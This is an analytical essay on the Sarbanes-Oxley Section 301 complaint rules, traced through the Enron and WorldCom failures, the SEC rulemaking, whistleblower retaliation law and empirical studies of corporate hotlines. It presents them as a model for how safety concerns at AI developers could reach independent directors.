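# Sarbanes-Oxley audit committee complaint procedures as a precedent for board-level AI safety escalation

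## Enron and WorldCom: how accounting warnings travelled before 2002

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate accounting and auditing, in 2002 after frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecommunications carrier WorldCom. Section 301 of the Act requires the audit committees of US-listed companies to set up procedures for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. Developers of advanced AI models now face a similar problem. An employee may conclude that a model is unsafe to train or release, the executives in charge may disagree, and the directors with the power to overrule them may never hear of it. Some developers have written policies for such concerns, and California requires the largest to offer an anonymous channel. How much developers can borrow from the accounting rule depends partly on what went wrong before it existed.

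### Boards, committees and auditors

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and oversees the people who run the business. Some directors are also executives. An independent director is not an executive and takes no fees from the company beyond board pay. Boards hand much of their detailed work to committees, including the audit committee, which oversees financial reporting and the external auditor.

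The external auditor is an outside firm that examines the accounts and gives investors an opinion on them. That opinion is valuable because the firm is independent of the company, which is why the Congressional Research Service (2002) asked whether Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had compromised its independence by doing extensive consulting work for Enron. Internal audit is a department of the company's own employees, who check its operations and controls. Internal control over financial reporting means the processes that give reasonable assurance that the published accounts are reliable, such as rules on who must approve an entry and what paperwork must support it. Such controls were missing at WorldCom, where accounting staff could book hundreds of millions of dollars on the basis of an email or a spoken instruction from a senior person.

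Directors depend on what others, mostly executives, tell them. Executives at Enron and WorldCom stopped, filtered and delayed concerns, or tried to. A management bypass is a route by which a concern can reach independent directors without an executive being able to do any of these things.

### Enron: a letter to the chief executive

Sherron Watkins was an Enron vice president who had started her career as an Andersen auditor. In June 2001 she began working for Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, on a list of assets that Enron might sell. *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's transcript of her sworn testimony, details what she found and whom she told.

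Enron had hedged some of these assets with entities called the Raptors, which Watkins understood to belong to a partnership that Fastow ran. A hedge should transfer a possible loss to someone else. The Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million under their hedges, but they had essentially no other business, and Enron's own stock backed the debt. No outsider had absorbed the $700 million loss, so it would fall on Enron's shareholders. Watkins worked this out in three or four weeks. Colleagues in the finance group already knew, and they explained it to her without any sign of worry.

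Watkins did not confront Fastow or the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, because she expected to lose her job if she did. Skilling resigned on 14 August 2001. Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, took over as chief executive and invited questions for a staff meeting, and Watkins sent him an unsigned letter (she dated it to 14 August in her statement and to the 15th in a later answer). On 16 August she gave up her anonymity and showed the letter to Cindy Olson, the head of human resources, who urged her to see Lay in person. The next day she gave a version of it, with two further memos, to Rex Rogers, the associate general counsel. She also discussed her concerns with Jeffrey McMahon, a former treasurer of the company, and with James Hecker, a partner at Andersen, who wrote a memo of the call and raised the matter inside his firm. She offered her papers to Rick Buy, the chief risk officer, but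 he said he would rather not see them.

She met Lay on 22 August for a little over half an hour. By her account, he took her seriously and promised to look into her concerns. By then at least half a dozen people knew about them, all of them Enron executives or partners in its audit firm. Lay sat on the board but was not an independent director.

Watkins had asked Lay to keep Vinson & Elkins out of the review because the law firm had approved many of the deals in question, but it got the work anyway. *Class 4* (Baird and Picker, 2002) assigns law students the firm's letter of findings to James Derrick, Enron's general counsel, which opens by noting that he had requested the investigation. Members of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce read into the hearing record the lawyers' outline for a meeting with Lay and Derrick. According to the outline, the reviewers would not second-guess Andersen's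 accounting, analyse the transactions in detail or carry out a discovery-style inquiry, and Derrick had decided against hiring an independent accountant. Watkins did not learn of these limits during her three-hour interview on 10 September. When asked later whether a review on those terms could have dealt with her concerns, she answered that the accounting was the central issue.

Vinson & Elkins reported on 15 October that Enron's accounting had been appropriate but that the "cosmetics" were bad. The law firm had relied on Andersen, which reviewed its own earlier work, and told Watkins that no other accounting firm could have become familiar with the material in time. On 16 October, Enron disclosed that it had unwound the Raptors and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

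In *Outside law firm probed complaints*, Graczyk reported the lawyers' defence from the later criminal trial of Skilling and Lay. Max Hendrick, who worked on the review, testified that many of Watkins's concerns came from office gossip and from footnotes in financial reports. He was right about the footnotes, but that is hardly a criticism, since one of them disclosed $500 million of revenue from the Raptors. Hendrick also said the review had found no evidence that the company sought retaliation. Watkins had testified that Fastow wanted her fired and her computer seized, which she knew only because Olson told her. Both accounts can be true. Fastow got the laptop, but Watkins copied her files first, moved to human resources at her own request and kept her job.

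Watkins was not in the boardroom, so she could give only the latest date by which the independent directors knew of her letter. On 31 October, eleven weeks after she wrote it, Lay told her that the company had formed a special committee of the board, with new lawyers and accountants, to examine her concerns. Directors may have heard something sooner, but this was the first inquiry outside management's control that she could point to. William Powers, a law school dean, joined the board that day and led the investigation with a team of 19 lawyers and 13 accountants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Schemes Reflect Culture, Report's Author Says*. His staff did not telephone Watkins until 13 December, when Enron was already bankrupt.

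The Powers report (2002), sent to the board on 1 February, supported Sherron Watkins's analysis of the Raptors. Powers and his colleagues also concluded that Andersen had probably failed in its duty to tell the board of its concerns about controls over these deals, so the external auditor's route to the directors had not worked either. In a statement carried in CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), Andersen's managing partner, C.E. Andrews, dismissed the report as a "self-review" that shifted blame away from the board. Andrews had an interest in saying so, but he had a point, because the investigating committee belonged to the board whose conduct was in question.

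Enron is good evidence that a warning can fail even if nobody suppresses it. Lay read Watkins's letter, met her and ordered a review. The warning failed because management chose the reviewer and set the question. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with a staff survey that Lay ran over the Labor Day weekend. Watkins knew of at least a dozen people who had entered serious concerns about the accounting, but she had to ask Vinson & Elkins to look at the survey.

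It is much less clear whether independent directors would have handled the letter better in August. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2002) put in evidence draft minutes of the February 1999 meeting of Enron's Audit and Compliance Committee, next to a chart of "red flags" which, in the subcommittee's view, the board had known about. Lay told Watkins that the board had seen the Raptor deals, but she suspected that it had seen only high-level summaries. A complaint that bypasses management still depends on directors to act on it, and directors who have already approved a transaction may be slow to accept that it was a sham.

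### WorldCom: a call to the audit committee's chair

WorldCom's fraud was simpler than Enron's. The company paid other carriers to use their lines, and these line costs were its largest expense. From early 2001 Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, had his staff move part of them into asset accounts, as though WorldCom had bought equipment. A company charges an ordinary expense against profit at once but spreads the cost of an asset over years, so each transfer raised current profit. In the third quarter of 2001 a transfer of $743 million cut reported line costs from 50% of revenue to 42%. The transfers totalled about $3.85 billion over five quarters.

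Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, reconstructed the events for WorldCom's board, which all three had joined after the fraud came out. They could not interview Sullivan, the former chief executive Bernard Ebbers or the controller David Myers. At the time, a U.S. House of Representatives committee also agreed, at the Justice Department's request, not to call the two people most relevant here: Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, and Max Bobbitt, the director who chaired the audit committee. The sequence of events therefore relies on emails, ledgers and the witnesses who were willing to talk.

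Many WorldCom employees knew about the transfers. By January 2002, people in the property accounting group were refusing to book them, and a colleague in another department had declined to allocate them in the company's reports. After seeing a report that omitted the latest transfer, one director of accounting emailed Myers, "Where do I sign my confession?" None of this reached the board. The property accountants told Beresford and colleagues that they had "nowhere to lodge their complaints", because their own superiors were requesting or making the entries and they believed internal audit reported to Sullivan. The employee handbook told staff to report unlawful conduct to their managers or human resources, and the company had no system that might have encouraged them to approach an outside director.

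These are recollections, some from people who had handled the entries and had reason to say they had no choice. Other evidence suggests that a reporting channel alone would not have been enough. At the end of May 2002, a manager in general accounting told colleagues that he was leaving because the entries made him uncomfortable. Several finance staff met to discuss it and seemed to feel the same, but none of them went to internal audit, human resources, the lawyers or the audit committee. Beresford and colleagues found that employees expected to lose their jobs if they objected forcefully.

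That same month, Sullivan kept a budget breakdown from the board. Managers in operations had prepared a slide for the directors' meeting of 23 May that split the $4.9 billion capital budget into $2.4 billion for operations and $2.5 billion labelled "Corporate". The managers did not know that the "Corporate" figure included the disguised line costs; they only wanted to show how little they had left to cut. Sullivan persuaded the chief operating officer to drop the split and promised to raise the matter with the chief executive himself.

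Cooper's department had come across the same number the previous December. One of her managers asked what the large "Corporate" spending was, and soon afterwards someone removed most of it from the chart. The auditors did not pursue it. They were doing operational audits at the time, and one said the group did not want to seem to be digging in Sullivan's "backyard". In late May 2002 they brought forward a follow-up audit and expanded it to cover the accounting.

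On 29 May a finance manager explained part of a discrepancy to Cooper's team as "prepaid capacity", a term they had apparently never heard. Myers began sending Cooper emails questioning the need for the audit. About a week later Sullivan asked her to delay it until the third quarter so that management could "clean up" some items first. Cooper continued the audit, and Gene Morse, one of her managers, got access to the computerised journal and quickly found the entries, which were very large and in round dollars. On 17 June Cooper and a colleague went from office to office until they reached Myers, who admitted that he had no support for the entries.

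Early in the audit, Cooper had already raised the matter with Bobbitt and with Farrell Malone, a partner at KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen as external auditor. She told Bobbitt that Sullivan was resisting. Both men encouraged her but wanted more information before taking the matter to the full committee. On the morning of 20 June, Sullivan asked Bobbitt to wait until the end of the week, but Bobbitt refused, and the audit committee met that day. Sullivan argued that the costs would match future revenue. Some of the non-accountants found this reasonable, and the directors gave him until Monday to put his argument in writing. On Monday 24 June, KPMG rejected his theory and Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. Myers resigned. Sullivan refused to resign, and the board fired him. WorldCom told the public on 25 June, 27 days after Cooper's team first heard of prepaid capacity.

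The bypass worked quickly. Sullivan asked Cooper and then Bobbitt for more time, but neither gave it to him. Cooper was not using a complaint channel, however, so her success does not prove what one can do. She was a vice president who could demand documents and question the controller. Although her department reported to Sullivan for many purposes, the audit committee had to meet internal audit without management present and had a say in any decision to dismiss its head. An anonymous clerk with the same suspicion would have had none of these powers or protections, and Bobbitt would have had much less evidence.

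Timing also helped, because Ebbers had left in April and KPMG had no earlier audit opinion to defend. Before that spring, the same audit committee had met for about three to five hours a year, and Beresford and colleagues thought it unlikely that it would have learned of anything short of flagrant fraud. Thornburgh (2003), the bankruptcy court's examiner, told the Senate that the breakdown in WorldCom's controls and governance extended well beyond the accounting fraud. One success under new conditions is weak evidence of how often such a route would work.

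Congress wrote its complaint rule for employees like those in WorldCom's property accounting department, who had seen the false entries. Unlike Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, they had no direct line to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee. Many engineers and researchers at an AI developer would be in the accountants' position, able to see the evidence but without access to the board. The question for those companies is whether a safety concern can still reach independent directors after executives have heard and rejected it.

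## Section 301 and the SEC rule: what the law required and what it left open

Section 301 deals mainly with who may sit on an audit committee and what powers the committee has. The complaint rule is two short clauses, which Congress added to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main US statute on share trading, as Section 10A(m)(4). According to GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, each audit committee "shall establish procedures" for "the receipt, retention, and treatment of complaints received by the issuer" (the company whose securities investors hold) about "accounting, internal accounting controls, or auditing matters". It must also establish procedures for "the confidential, anonymous submission by employees of the issuer" of concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters".

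The complaints clause applies regardless of who complains. If a supplier writes in about a backdated invoice, the company needs a way to log the letter, keep it and deal with it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted its rule under Section 301 in a 2003 release, *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. The release confirms that the source of a complaint generally makes no difference.

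The anonymity clause covers only employees. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers told the SEC that investment funds rarely have employees, because outside firms do the work, and suggested including the staff of those firms. The SEC encouraged the stock exchanges to consider this but put nothing in its own rule. Contractors at ordinary companies can also complain, but the clause gives them no anonymous route. A few commenters, including the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, wanted to narrow the clause to employees in financial reporting. The SEC declined because the statute has no such limit. It was probably right, since the slide that Scott Sullivan kept from WorldCom's board came from managers in operations.

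Congress did not define "confidential, anonymous", and the two words mean different things. A report is confidential if the recipient knows who made it but does not reveal the name, and anonymous if the recipient does not know. The most workable reading is that a company must accept unsigned reports and keep the names on signed ones confidential.

The most important word in either clause may be "procedures". Section 301 requires the committee to establish procedures for complaints, but not to read the complaints itself, so a committee may route complaints around management but doesn't have to. It could approve a policy under which the general counsel reads every complaint, decides which ones are serious and gives the directors a summary each quarter. That would count as establishing procedures, and nothing in the text forbids it. At Enron, such a policy would have sent Sherron Watkins's letter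 to the general counsel, James Derrick.

### From Congress to the stock exchanges

Congress gave the SEC 270 days to direct the stock exchanges, by rule, to refuse a listing to any company that did not meet Section 301's requirements. The SEC adopted Rule 10A-3 on 9 April 2003, and the rule took effect on 25 April, a day before the deadline. The exchanges then had until 15 July to propose matching listing standards and until 1 December to get them approved. Most companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004, or by 31 October 2004 if that came sooner. Foreign companies and those with less than $25 million in both revenue and publicly held shares had until 31 July 2005.

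The rule has changed little since. As of 16 June 2026, the government's online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, listed the last amendment as January 2008. The rule's paragraph on complaints repeats the statute almost word for word.

A company without complaint procedures can lose its listing, but the exchange must first give it a chance to fix the problem. The exchanges' ordinary delisting procedures include notice, a hearing and an appeal. Some commenters wanted a deadline of 30 or 90 days for fixing problems, but the SEC left the timing to the exchanges.

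Detecting noncompliance depends heavily on the company itself, which must notify its exchange promptly once an executive officer becomes aware of a material breach. The SEC also considered requiring regular confirmations of compliance but decided not to, although the New York and American exchanges said they already required them or planned to. So if executives let the complaint procedures lapse, the duty to report the lapse arises only when one of those same executives becomes aware of it.

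Delisting also hurts the shareholders whom the rule is supposed to protect, because it makes their shares harder to sell, so an exchange has good reason to delist only a company that refuses to comply. The rule requires that complaint procedures exist, so a committee that has sound procedures on paper but ignores a serious complaint has not obviously broken Rule 10A-3, though it may face a lawsuit or an SEC investigation for other reasons.

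The rule applies to listed companies of every size, about 7,250 of them when the SEC adopted it, and to companies that have listed only bonds. It does not cover private companies or companies that file SEC reports but have no listed securities. An AI developer without listed securities therefore has no duty under Section 301, however large it is.

Most of the exemptions are for entities that lack a conventional board, such as unit investment trusts, issuers of asset-backed securities and foreign governments. Some foreign companies that have a separate board of auditors instead of an audit committee are exempt from the independence test, but the board of auditors takes on the complaint duty as far as local law permits. If a company has no audit committee, the whole board counts as the committee, and every director must be independent.

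During a newly listed company's first 90 days, only one audit committee member has to pass the independence test, and a minority may still fail it until the end of the first year. The requirement to set up complaint procedures has no similar delay, so committee members who take other fees from the company may help design them.

### What a committee can do with a complaint

The rest of Section 301 gives directors the means to investigate complaints, which would otherwise be of little use to them. These provisions address what went wrong at Enron more directly than the complaint clauses do.

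Audit committee members may not take fees from the company beyond their board pay or be affiliated with it, which broadly means controlling it or being under its control. The SEC extended the fee ban to indirect payments, such as those made through a spouse or a firm that sells the company legal, accounting, consulting or banking advice. Under this test, no partner at Vinson & Elkins could have sat on Enron's audit committee. However, a director whose employer lends to the company or trades with it can still pass unless the exchange's own rules are stricter.

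The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them whatever the committee determines. Commenters overwhelmingly opposed capping this funding. The American Bar Association noted that the draft rule covered advisers' fees but not the committee's own running costs, and the SEC added those. So a committee that receives a letter like Watkins's can appoint a law firm that never worked on the deals and have new accountants examine the entries, at the company's expense and without asking the chief executive.

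The committee does not have to do any of this. The SEC noted that a committee may still take advice from the company's in-house lawyers or its regular outside firm, and need not retain independent counsel. A committee in 2005 could lawfully have given Watkins's letter to Vinson & Elkins, as Kenneth Lay did in 2001, although independent directors would have made that choice.

Section 301 also made the audit committee, rather than management, responsible for the external auditor. The committee appoints the firm, sets its pay, oversees its work and settles its disagreements with management, and the firm reports directly to the committee. The SEC reasoned that an auditor who sees management as the employer has less incentive to raise concerns. This matters for complaints because the auditor is often best able to tell a committee whether an accusation about the accounts makes sense.

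The SEC asked whether audit committees should also be in charge of the internal auditor. The Institute of Internal Auditors and the National Association of Corporate Directors were in favour, but most commenters on the point were against, including the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and the American Bar Association. The SEC did not require it, although the warning that worked at WorldCom had come from internal audit.

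### Why the SEC prescribed no procedures

The SEC started from a problem that Enron and WorldCom had exposed: managers may not want to report their own questionable practices, and employees may fear reprisals for speaking up. It reasoned that formal procedures should encourage disclosure and alert the audit committee before a problem has serious consequences. However, it declined to specify what the procedures should contain.

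The SEC let each audit committee design its own complaint procedures because listed companies vary widely. Procedures that suit a very small company with few employees could be quite different from those that suit a multinational with thousands of staff in many countries, so the SEC rejected a "one-size-fits-all" approach.

The SEC received more than 185 comments on the whole rule, and opinion on the complaint procedures divided largely by interest. Professional bodies, banks, Nasdaq and the big accounting firms wanted flexibility. Firms that sold hotlines, such as Confidential Communications Services and The HR Hotline, wanted specific procedures, as did several investors: the California Public Employees' Retirement System, the State of Wisconsin Investment Board and the Teamsters union. *Summary of Comments* (Minton, 2003), which Minton prepared as an SEC lawyer, calls this second group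 a "significant minority" and records their argument that only specific procedures would make the process independent enough.

Salesmanship doesn't fully explain that argument, since pension funds made it with no hotlines to sell, and The Network, a company that did run hotlines, sided with the majority. The companies that asked for flexibility also had a financial interest, because they would have to pay for anything the SEC prescribed. Nobody could tell how much they would have to pay, and when the SEC asked for data on the costs of the audit committee rules, it received no specific figures.

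The SEC's concern about varied companies is a good argument against prescribing equipment, but a much weaker one against setting a minimum standard for independence. A company of 40 people does not need a 24-hour call centre in 30 languages, but it could have sent every accounting complaint, unedited, to at least one independent director for almost no cost. A large company would have needed to sort its complaints, because a hotline for thousands of staff attracts many about unrelated matters such as pay. The rule could still have specified who sorts them and what they must pass on.

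### What the law never required

The only word in Section 301 that covers how a committee should respond to a complaint is "treatment," which neither Congress nor the SEC defined. The committee has no express duty to investigate, no deadline for deciding whether to investigate, and no obligation to tell the complainant what it found. Giving feedback to an anonymous employee would take a two-way channel, which the law does not require either. Companies must retain complaints, but the section sets no retention period.

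Companies have no duty to publish anything about complaints. In the same release, the SEC added several disclosures about audit committees. Companies must name the members, and those that rely on certain exemptions must assess whether this harms the committee's independence. None of the new disclosures covers how many complaints arrived, how many had substance or how many reached a director. Shareholders therefore cannot tell how much a complaint channel is used, if at all, and researchers have had to find other ways to test these channels.

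The subject matter is also narrow. An employee's report of a dangerous product, a forged safety test or the mistreatment of customers falls outside both clauses unless the matter also affects the accounts. Companies may open the same hotline to other concerns, but Section 301 does not require the audit committee to have procedures for those reports.

Some of these omissions are defensible. A duty to investigate every complaint would overwhelm a committee with trivial ones, and directors already owe the company a general duty of care. But Congress could have required something less demanding, as it did for external auditors in the same part of the Exchange Act. Since 1995, Section 10A(b) has required an auditor who comes across a possible illegal act to determine whether it is likely to have occurred and, unless it is clearly inconsequential, to make sure the audit committee knows of it. The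 auditor must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company does not put it right, and that failure is serious enough to affect the audit opinion or make the auditor resign. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must resign or report to the SEC, and an auditor who resigns must still send the SEC the report. Section 10A(m) requires no such steps after an employee's complaint.

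### Retaliation, and the route outside the company

Anonymity can protect employees from the dismissal that WorldCom's staff said they feared, but not when only a few people could have known what the report contains. The SEC's release also pointed to Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars listed companies and certain others from firing, demoting, threatening or otherwise punishing an employee for reporting fraud.

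The report can go to a federal agency, a member of Congress, the employee's supervisor or anyone at the company with authority to investigate misconduct. That group should include an audit committee. The employee must reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, that the conduct breaks an SEC rule or a federal law against securities fraud, mail, wire or bank fraud, or fraud on shareholders. The employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can move the case to a federal court if the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint. An employee who wins can get the job back, with lost pay, interest and legal costs.

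Section 806 does not cover every complaint that an employee can make through the Section 301 channel. Careless bookkeeping, for example, can be reported through the channel but is not one of the offences listed in Section 806. Safety concerns are even less likely to be covered, because an engineer who tells directors that a product is dangerous has not reported fraud unless the company has also misled its investors about the danger.

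The other difficulty is proof, which the US Supreme Court has made easier for employees. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS dismissed him soon afterwards. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not required proof that UBS meant to retaliate. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that an employee must show that the complaint contributed to the dismissal but does not have to prove a retaliatory motive. The employer can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These cases can also take years. In February 2025, 13 years after Murray lost his job, the appeals court set the verdict aside again, this time because of how the judge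 had explained the word "contributing" to the jury.

In 2010 Congress opened a second route with the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial regulation law passed after the 2008 crisis. The Act offers money to people who report violations to the SEC, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Supreme Court Adopts Narrow View of "Whistleblower" Under Dodd-Frank* explains. A whistleblower whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of what the authorities collect. The Act also has its own remedy for retaliation, with double back pay and direct access to federal court.

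For some years it was unclear whether the Dodd-Frank remedy covered people who had complained only inside their company. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, Digital Realty Trust fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported possible securities violations to senior management. He had not gone to the SEC, and in February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him. Justice Ginsburg's opinion, summarised in SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, held that the remedy does not extend to someone who has not reported to the SEC. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) describes this as a rejection of the broader reading that would have covered internal reports.

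After Somers, internal reporters still have the protection of Sarbanes-Oxley, which the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections* points out covers internal and external whistleblowers alike. But someone who uses only the Section 301 channel gets the weaker of the two remedies, with the shorter deadline and no prospect of an award. Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) warned that employees might now skip internal reporting and go straight to the SEC.

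That prediction about incentives was made in the month of the ruling, and the SEC's award rules work against it to some extent. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the information as received on the date of the internal report. Using the internal channel can also increase the award. A well-advised employee therefore reports to both the company and the SEC. This may help the audit committee, because an executive tempted to bury a complaint has to consider that the SEC may already have a copy.

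### The French objection

US companies extended their new hotlines to staff abroad, and in France this brought them into conflict with the data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). The SEC's rule accommodated foreign boards of auditors, employee directors and controlling shareholders, but this did not resolve a conflict with privacy law.

On 26 May 2005 the CNIL refused to authorise two schemes. One would have let employees at McDonald's France report colleagues to the American parent company by post or fax. The other was a telephone and internet line at the Compagnie européenne d'accumulateurs (CEAC), a battery maker in the American Exide group. The CNIL thought that such schemes could lead to an organised system of workplace denunciation and that anonymity made slander more likely. It also objected that employees would not learn of an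 accusation against them when the company recorded their details, and so could not contest it.

These objections were to anonymous reporting itself, which Section 301 required. A company with a US listing and French staff therefore appeared unable to comply with both countries' laws.

The CNIL settled the matter within the year by issuing guidance in November 2005 and a general authorisation on 8 December. The authorisation let a company run a hotline without individual approval if it accepted certain conditions. The hotline had to deal mainly with accounting, auditing, banking and bribery. The company could handle anonymous reports, with precautions, but could not encourage them. It had to inform the accused, though it could secure the evidence first. American companies could therefore run a channel compatible with Section 301, but they had to keep it close to the section's narrow subject.

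European law has since gone well beyond Section 301 in most respects. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give the reporter feedback within a further three months. It covers product safety as well as financial services. It leaves each member state to decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, the issue that had divided France and the United States.

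## Tests and counts of corporate hotlines

Companies could design their own complaint procedures, and most large ones set up a hotline (a telephone number, web form or email address) and hired an outside vendor to run it. A hotline does what Congress wanted only if employees use it, their reports about accounting reach the audit committee, and the committee acts on them. Researchers know a good deal about employees' use of hotlines, little about which reports reach directors, and almost nothing about what directors then do.

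### The path of a report

*The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), by Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes, involved sending invented concerns to company hotlines. In an example from the paper, a supervisor tells an accounts clerk to hold suppliers' invoices until the next quarter. The clerk does not know whether the company has already recorded, or accrued, the expense, and she does not want to ask. If it has, paying late only keeps the cash in its account for longer. If it has not, the quarter's costs are too low and its profit is too high.

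An employee finds the hotline in the company's code of conduct, which the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require their listed companies to publish. Executives usually help write the code, so they can influence her before she reports anything. They can make the hotline prominent or hard to find, and they can welcome anonymous reports or urge people to give their names.

A whistleblower can phone the vendor, where an operator types up her account and reads it back to her, or she can write the report herself online. She can usually use a PIN to check later whether the company has replied, which lets her stay anonymous throughout. The vendor works for the company and does not investigate, but passes her report to the people the company has chosen. Those people may all be executives or their staff, so management can regain control at this step. The audit committee can prevent this by having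 the vendor send the committee's chair a copy of every report about accounting.

Compliance or legal staff then triage the report, deciding who will investigate it and whether the board should hear of it. Soltes lists the general counsel, internal audit, occupational safety and human resources among the possible destinations. If staff read the clerk's report as a sign of false accounts, they will send it to internal audit and may alert the committee, but if they read it as a grievance against a supervisor, they will send it to human resources and no director will see it. Triage gives management another way to control the report, since these staff usually answer to the general counsel or the chief executive. They can also misjudge a report in good faith.

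The person who orders an investigation also controls it by choosing the investigator and setting the question, as James Derrick did at Enron. A company may also barely investigate. Soltes quotes a forensic audit manager at ADT, a home security company whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. By the manager's account, nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. Callers had reported one scheme more than seven times over two years, and it cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

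The audit committee typically learns about hotline reports from a periodic summary, which gives the number of reports in each category and a few lines on the serious ones. The compliance or legal department writes the summary, so management has a last chance to decide what the directors know. A director who reads "accounts payable, one report, not substantiated" cannot tell whether anyone opened the ledger. The clerk cannot correct the summary. Several companies told Soltes that they would not share the outcome of an investigation, so the clerk may never learn what the company concluded or what the directors heard.

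### Moberly's structural model

*Sarbanes-Oxley's Structural Model to Encourage Corporate Whistleblowers* (2006), by the law professor Richard Moberly, offers a theory of why the complaint rule should work. Earlier laws had mostly tried to encourage whistleblowers by punishing retaliation, which helps employees only after they have spoken up and suffered for it. Moberly argued that Section 301 instead changes the structure of the company, giving employees a way to bypass management so that executives cannot block their reports.

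The theory fits WorldCom well, since the property accountants there saw no way to report concerns to anyone above their own superiors. But it depends on the audit committee choosing to receive reports directly, because otherwise they go to management.

Moberly was much less hopeful in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions: Ten Years Later* (2012). He concluded that the Act had failed to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and that whistleblowers had played no significant part in uncovering the financial crisis of 2008. Studies of the hotlines themselves are a better test of complaint procedures than the crisis, because much of the reckless lending behind it was legal and had little to do with false accounts.

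### Whether employees can and do use hotlines

Soltes drew a random sample of 250 from 685 large and mid-sized US listed companies and tried to reach their hotlines. In the published version of the study, *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), one-fifth of the companies had at least one fault that hindered reporting. Some telephone lines were dead, and some web links led to an error message or the company's home page. One company's "anonymous" address accepted email only from its own staff accounts, which identify the sender. At another, the employee who answered the telephone thought it was a wrong number, then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an "anonymous" report. Soltes considered one-fifth a conservative estimate, partly because 19 companies kept some details behind a login and he could not test them.

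He then sent the companies four concerns, in random order over two months: a possible bribe, the invoices, harassment and discrimination. He used web forms where he could and email otherwise, because telephone operators wrote up the same concern so differently. About 90% of companies replied within two weeks, not counting automatic acknowledgements.

That is good evidence that companies don't just set up hotlines for show and then ignore them, but it doesn't show whether they investigate, because Soltes framed his concerns as questions about what someone might be about to do, so that no company would start an expensive inquiry. Companies often asked for more details, and he did not supply them. His sample also makes hotlines in general look better than they are. The average company in it was worth $32 billion, about five times the average for the whole stock market, and large companies are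 more likely to have a dedicated compliance department.

Soltes found wording that discouraged anonymous reports at 13% of the companies, usually a request that employees give their names. These companies tended to have more recent violations of the law, and a statistical model rated them as more likely to have weak financial controls. They may have wanted to suppress reports, but a company with many problems may also ask for names because signed reports are quicker to investigate. Companies with weaker predicted controls were also less likely to have a faulty hotline, so a company that discouraged anonymous reports could still have a working hotline.

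Employees use hotlines heavily, but rarely for the accounting complaints Congress had in mind. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 US listed companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, the largest hotline vendor, and covered 2004 to 2017, according to Welch's *Value of Compliance Data* (2021). Human resources matters, such as harassment and discrimination, made up 54.9% of the reports. Accounting and financial concerns made up 0.7%, or fewer than 14 reports per company over the whole period. Workplace safety, which Section 301 does not cover, made up 8.1%.

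Only a tiny share of hotline reports concern accounting, so even an audit committee that distrusts management needs someone to triage them. One report of false entries could matter more than a thousand about shift patterns. Few employees ever see fraud, so the tiny share does not prove that they kept quiet about it.

Stubben and Welch also found that the share of reports about accounting fell after 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act began to offer rewards for going to the SEC. Some employees may have taken their evidence there instead. But many other things changed in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show that the rewards caused the decline.

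NAVEX, a hotline vendor, counted 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025, an average of about 585 each. It left out organisations with fewer than ten reports, so the figures exclude hotlines that almost nobody uses. In NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026), organisations substantiated 83% of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, the highest rate for any of 24 categories. The organisations assessed these reports themselves, and an immediate danger is easier to confirm than a disputed accounting judgement or a risk that may never materialise.

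An article on Stubben and Welch's research, reproduced by NAVEX Global (2018), mentions that many leadership teams had a "goal" of receiving no hotline reports. They could easily achieve this by not telling employees about the hotline. The article also cites a 2014 survey by the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. Directors who see only a low count therefore cannot tell whether the company has few problems or its employees do not trust the hotline.

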